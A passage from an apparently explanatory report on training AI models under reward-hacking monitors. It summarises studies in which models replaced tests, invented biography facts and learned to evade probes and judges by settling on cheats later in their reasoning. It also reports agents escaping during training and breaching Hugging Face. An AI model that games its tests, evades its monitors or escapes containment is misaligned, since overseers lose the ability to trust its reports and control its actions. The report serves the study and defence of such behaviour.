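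A gentler option is screening, which leaves flagged answers out of training instead of penalising them. Screening with a probe eliminated the drift, but some runs still reward hacked through semantic evasion. Screening with a judge brought no benefit. The hiring company's vendor would be screening if it retrained its model only on applications that raised no alarm, but any manipulated applications the monitor missed would stay in the training data.

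Even screening with perfect labels failed in four of ten runs. The labels counted an answer as reward hacking only if it replaced the tests and did not solve the problem. Some answers replaced the tests and also solved the problem, so they stayed in training with their full reward, and the model kept learning to replace the tests. A developer who wants to stop tampering should therefore label every answer that tampers with the tests, including correct ones.

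Easier problems also reduced reward hacking. On the standard set, where the model initially solved 20 per cent of problems, every unmonitored run reward hacked. On a set where it initially solved 49 per cent, only 60 per cent of runs did, and reward hacking started about 70 steps later on average. Doubling the length of training on the easier set changed little, so the easier problems did more than delay reward hacking.

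The example of four answers suggests why. If one of the two honest programs had been correct, the average reward would have been 2 instead of 1.25. The missed cheat's reward would then have been only 1.5 above average, and training would have favoured the correct program just as much.

### Results for medical advice and biographies

Wong and colleagues combined several of these changes for the other two tasks. They lowered the monitors' thresholds, replaced some hard problems with easier ones, and used screening with the probe and a more capable judge.

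On medical advice, the probe's original threshold gave a TPR of 18 per cent and an FPR of 10 per cent on fixed examples, and did not reduce reward hacking. The new threshold gave a TPR of 75 per cent and an FPR of 48 per cent. With all the changes, the reward hacking rate fell by 22.4 percentage points, to about the level of a model trained without the loophole, while performance fell by 1.2 points. The improved judge reduced reward hacking by 23.2 points without reducing performance.

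An FPR of 48 per cent would make a monitor useless to the hiring company, whose staff would have to review nearly half of all honest applications. When screening is used in training, a false alarm removes only one answer that the program could have learned from. A builder may therefore need a different threshold for each use.

The judge did much better than the probe on biographies. Each score in the table runs from 0 to 1.

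| Model | Number of facts | Share of facts that are correct |
|---|---|---|
| Before training | 0.30 | 0.23 |
| Trained without the loophole | 0.37 | 0.49 |
| Trained with the loophole, no monitor | 0.96 | 0.11 |
| With the original judge | 0.93 | 0.09 |
| With the improved judge | 0.40 | 0.32 |
| With the improved probe | 0.88 | 0.11 |

The improved judge reduced the reward hacking rate by 86.2 percentage points, compared with 9 for the improved probe. The probe had caught 68 per cent of the invented biographies in a fixed set, but only about 30 per cent of those that appeared as the model learned to reward hack. Even with the improved judge, the share of correct facts was well below the 0.49 that the model reached without the loophole. Removing the extra weight on the number of facts worked better than monitoring its effects.

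These remedies relied on knowing the loophole, because Wong and colleagues used labelled examples of it to choose the thresholds for both medical advice and biographies. A developer who has not yet discovered a loophole has no such examples. They also tested only one small model, and a larger one might cheat in subtler ways.

### What a silent monitor shows

Several monitors in these experiments raised fewer alarms while becoming less useful. In *A Near-Zero Monitor Readout Is Not Evidence of Behavioral Control*, Zhou and Tao (2026) examined how much a developer can conclude from a low monitor score. They trained Llama 3.1 8B on programming problems where the reward depended on one visible test. The model could cheat by writing a program that passed only that test. Two other tests, which did not affect the reward, showed whether it had cheated.

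One of the three monitors was a probe. The other two, Cut and SCL, used the fact that this cheat requires no reasoning, so a model can settle on it at the start. Cut stops the model's written reasoning a quarter of the way through and asks for a program immediately. It does this four times and calculates the share of programs that match the model's final program. SCL does the same at five points in the reasoning and takes a weighted average. High scores are suspicious because they mean the model settled on its answer early.

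On 256 fixed answers, the AUROC was 0.78 for the probe, 0.75 for SCL and 0.73 for Cut. A language-model judge scored 0.51, so Zhou and Tao left it out of the training experiment. They then trained three models with each of the remaining monitors. The table gives the results for SCL and Cut, based on 128 answers at the end of each run. For the run without a monitor, it gives the SCL score.

| Run | Median score | Answers that cheated | Answers that passed every test |
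|---|---|---|---|
| SCL, first | 0 | 16% | 42% |
| SCL, second | 0 | 94% | 1% |
| SCL, third | 0 | 88% | 3% |
| Cut, first | 0 | 93% | 1% |
| Cut, second | 0 | 13% | 30% |
| Cut, third | 0 | 9% | 34% |
| No monitor | 1 | 98% | 0% |

All six monitored runs had a median score of 0, but the share of cheating answers ranged from 9 to 94 per cent. In the runs with the most cheating, the model had learned to settle on the cheat later in its reasoning. The average score was also misleading for Cut. It was 0.02 in the run with 93 per cent cheating and 0.13 and 0.15 in the other two, so a developer who chose the run with the lowest average would have picked the one with the most cheating.

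The way Zhou and Tao calculated the penalty made low scores easy to reach. For each group of eight answers to the same problem, the reward was

reward = task reward − max(z, 0), where z = (score − group average) / group standard deviation

An answer is penalised only if the model settled on it earlier than on the others in its group. If all eight answers score 1, none is penalised. The average penalty was between 0.17 and 0.26 in every SCL and Cut run, so logging the penalties would not have revealed the difference between them either.

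The probe failed for a simpler reason. Zhou and Tao had validated it on the hidden state at the end of the program, but the training software applied it to the hidden state after an added question about whether the answer was truthful. At that position, the probe's score was about one billionth from the first training step onward. In all three runs, between 95 and 97 per cent of answers were cheats, much the same as with no monitor. A developer can catch this kind of mistake by running a few known cheats through the complete training software before training begins.

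A near-zero score can therefore mean that the model cheats less, that it cheats in a way the monitor no longer detects, or that the monitor never worked. Zhou and Tao could distinguish these cases only because they had tests independent of both the reward and the monitor. A comparable check for the hiring system would be to have experienced recruiters assess a random sample of applications without seeing the model's scores.

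Three runs per monitor are enough to show that both outcomes can occur, but not how often. Even if none of the three runs had ended in widespread cheating, the true rate could still be as high as 63 per cent at the 95 per cent confidence level. If none of ten runs had, the limit would be 26 per cent. The runs with less cheating still had some, and it might have increased if training had continued beyond the 120 steps that Zhou and Tao allowed.

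### Keeping the monitor out of the reward

A developer can instead use a monitor to raise alarms without including its output in the reward. Training then does not directly reward answers for evading the monitor. The alarms alone also do not discourage cheating, so the developer has to use them to find the flaw in the task, fix it and train again.

OpenAI has adopted part of this approach. In September 2026, its *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* argued that developers should have to produce structured safety documentation before they continue any reinforcement learning run on a frontier model. Ideally, this would be a safety case, an evidence-based argument about risk like those used in aviation, though OpenAI describes that standard as an aspiration.

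According to The Indian Express' *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer*, OpenAI's guidelines recommend hiding a model's chain of thought from automated graders, so that training does not teach the model to evade monitors that read it. They also recommend adjusting graders to penalise attempts to exploit the training environment. Those penalties can create the same pressure that Wong and colleagues measured, even though the graders do not see the model's reasoning.

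Hiding a model's chain of thought from graders may not keep it fully informative. Wong and colleagues, and Zhou and Tao, cite evidence that rewarding or penalising only the model's outputs can also make its chain of thought less revealing. Developers therefore have to keep testing whether it is informative. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) reports that the company evaluates this during training and again before deployment.

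OpenAI also uses probes to trigger investigations. Help Net Security's *OpenAI puts major frontier AI training run on hold over cyber risks* (2026) describes classifiers that check the model's internal activity at every token it generates and pass possible problems to automated investigators. If staff cannot rule out a serious violation within 30 minutes, OpenAI expects them to pause the activity. The system adds an estimated 20 per cent to the compute used by the activity it monitors. As long as the system's scores are not part of the reward, training does not directly reward the model for evading it.

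Business Today's *OpenAI strengthens AI safety checks after models attempt unexpected actions during training* reports two results for the expanded system. When OpenAI replayed the records of the July attack on Hugging Face, the system raised an alarm about 30 minutes after the agents escaped, more than 30 hours before they breached Hugging Face. This was a static test, because the agents in the records had not faced the new monitor. In September, during a live training run, a model reached the internet through a configuration error. The system flagged this within 15 minutes, and a person began reviewing the alarm three minutes later. The September result is better evidence that the system can work during training, but a single detection does not show how many incidents it misses.

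Even if the monitor's scores are kept out of the reward, developers can still create pressure by choosing which runs to keep. Suppose 70 per cent of runs cheat and trigger the monitor, 20 per cent cheat without triggering it, and 10 per cent are honest. If the developer discards every run that triggers the monitor, two thirds of the remaining runs will be cheating. This selection is much weaker than a penalty on each of 102,400 answers, but it also favours cheating that the monitor misses. Repairing the task after an alarm is safer than repeating the run until there is no alarm.
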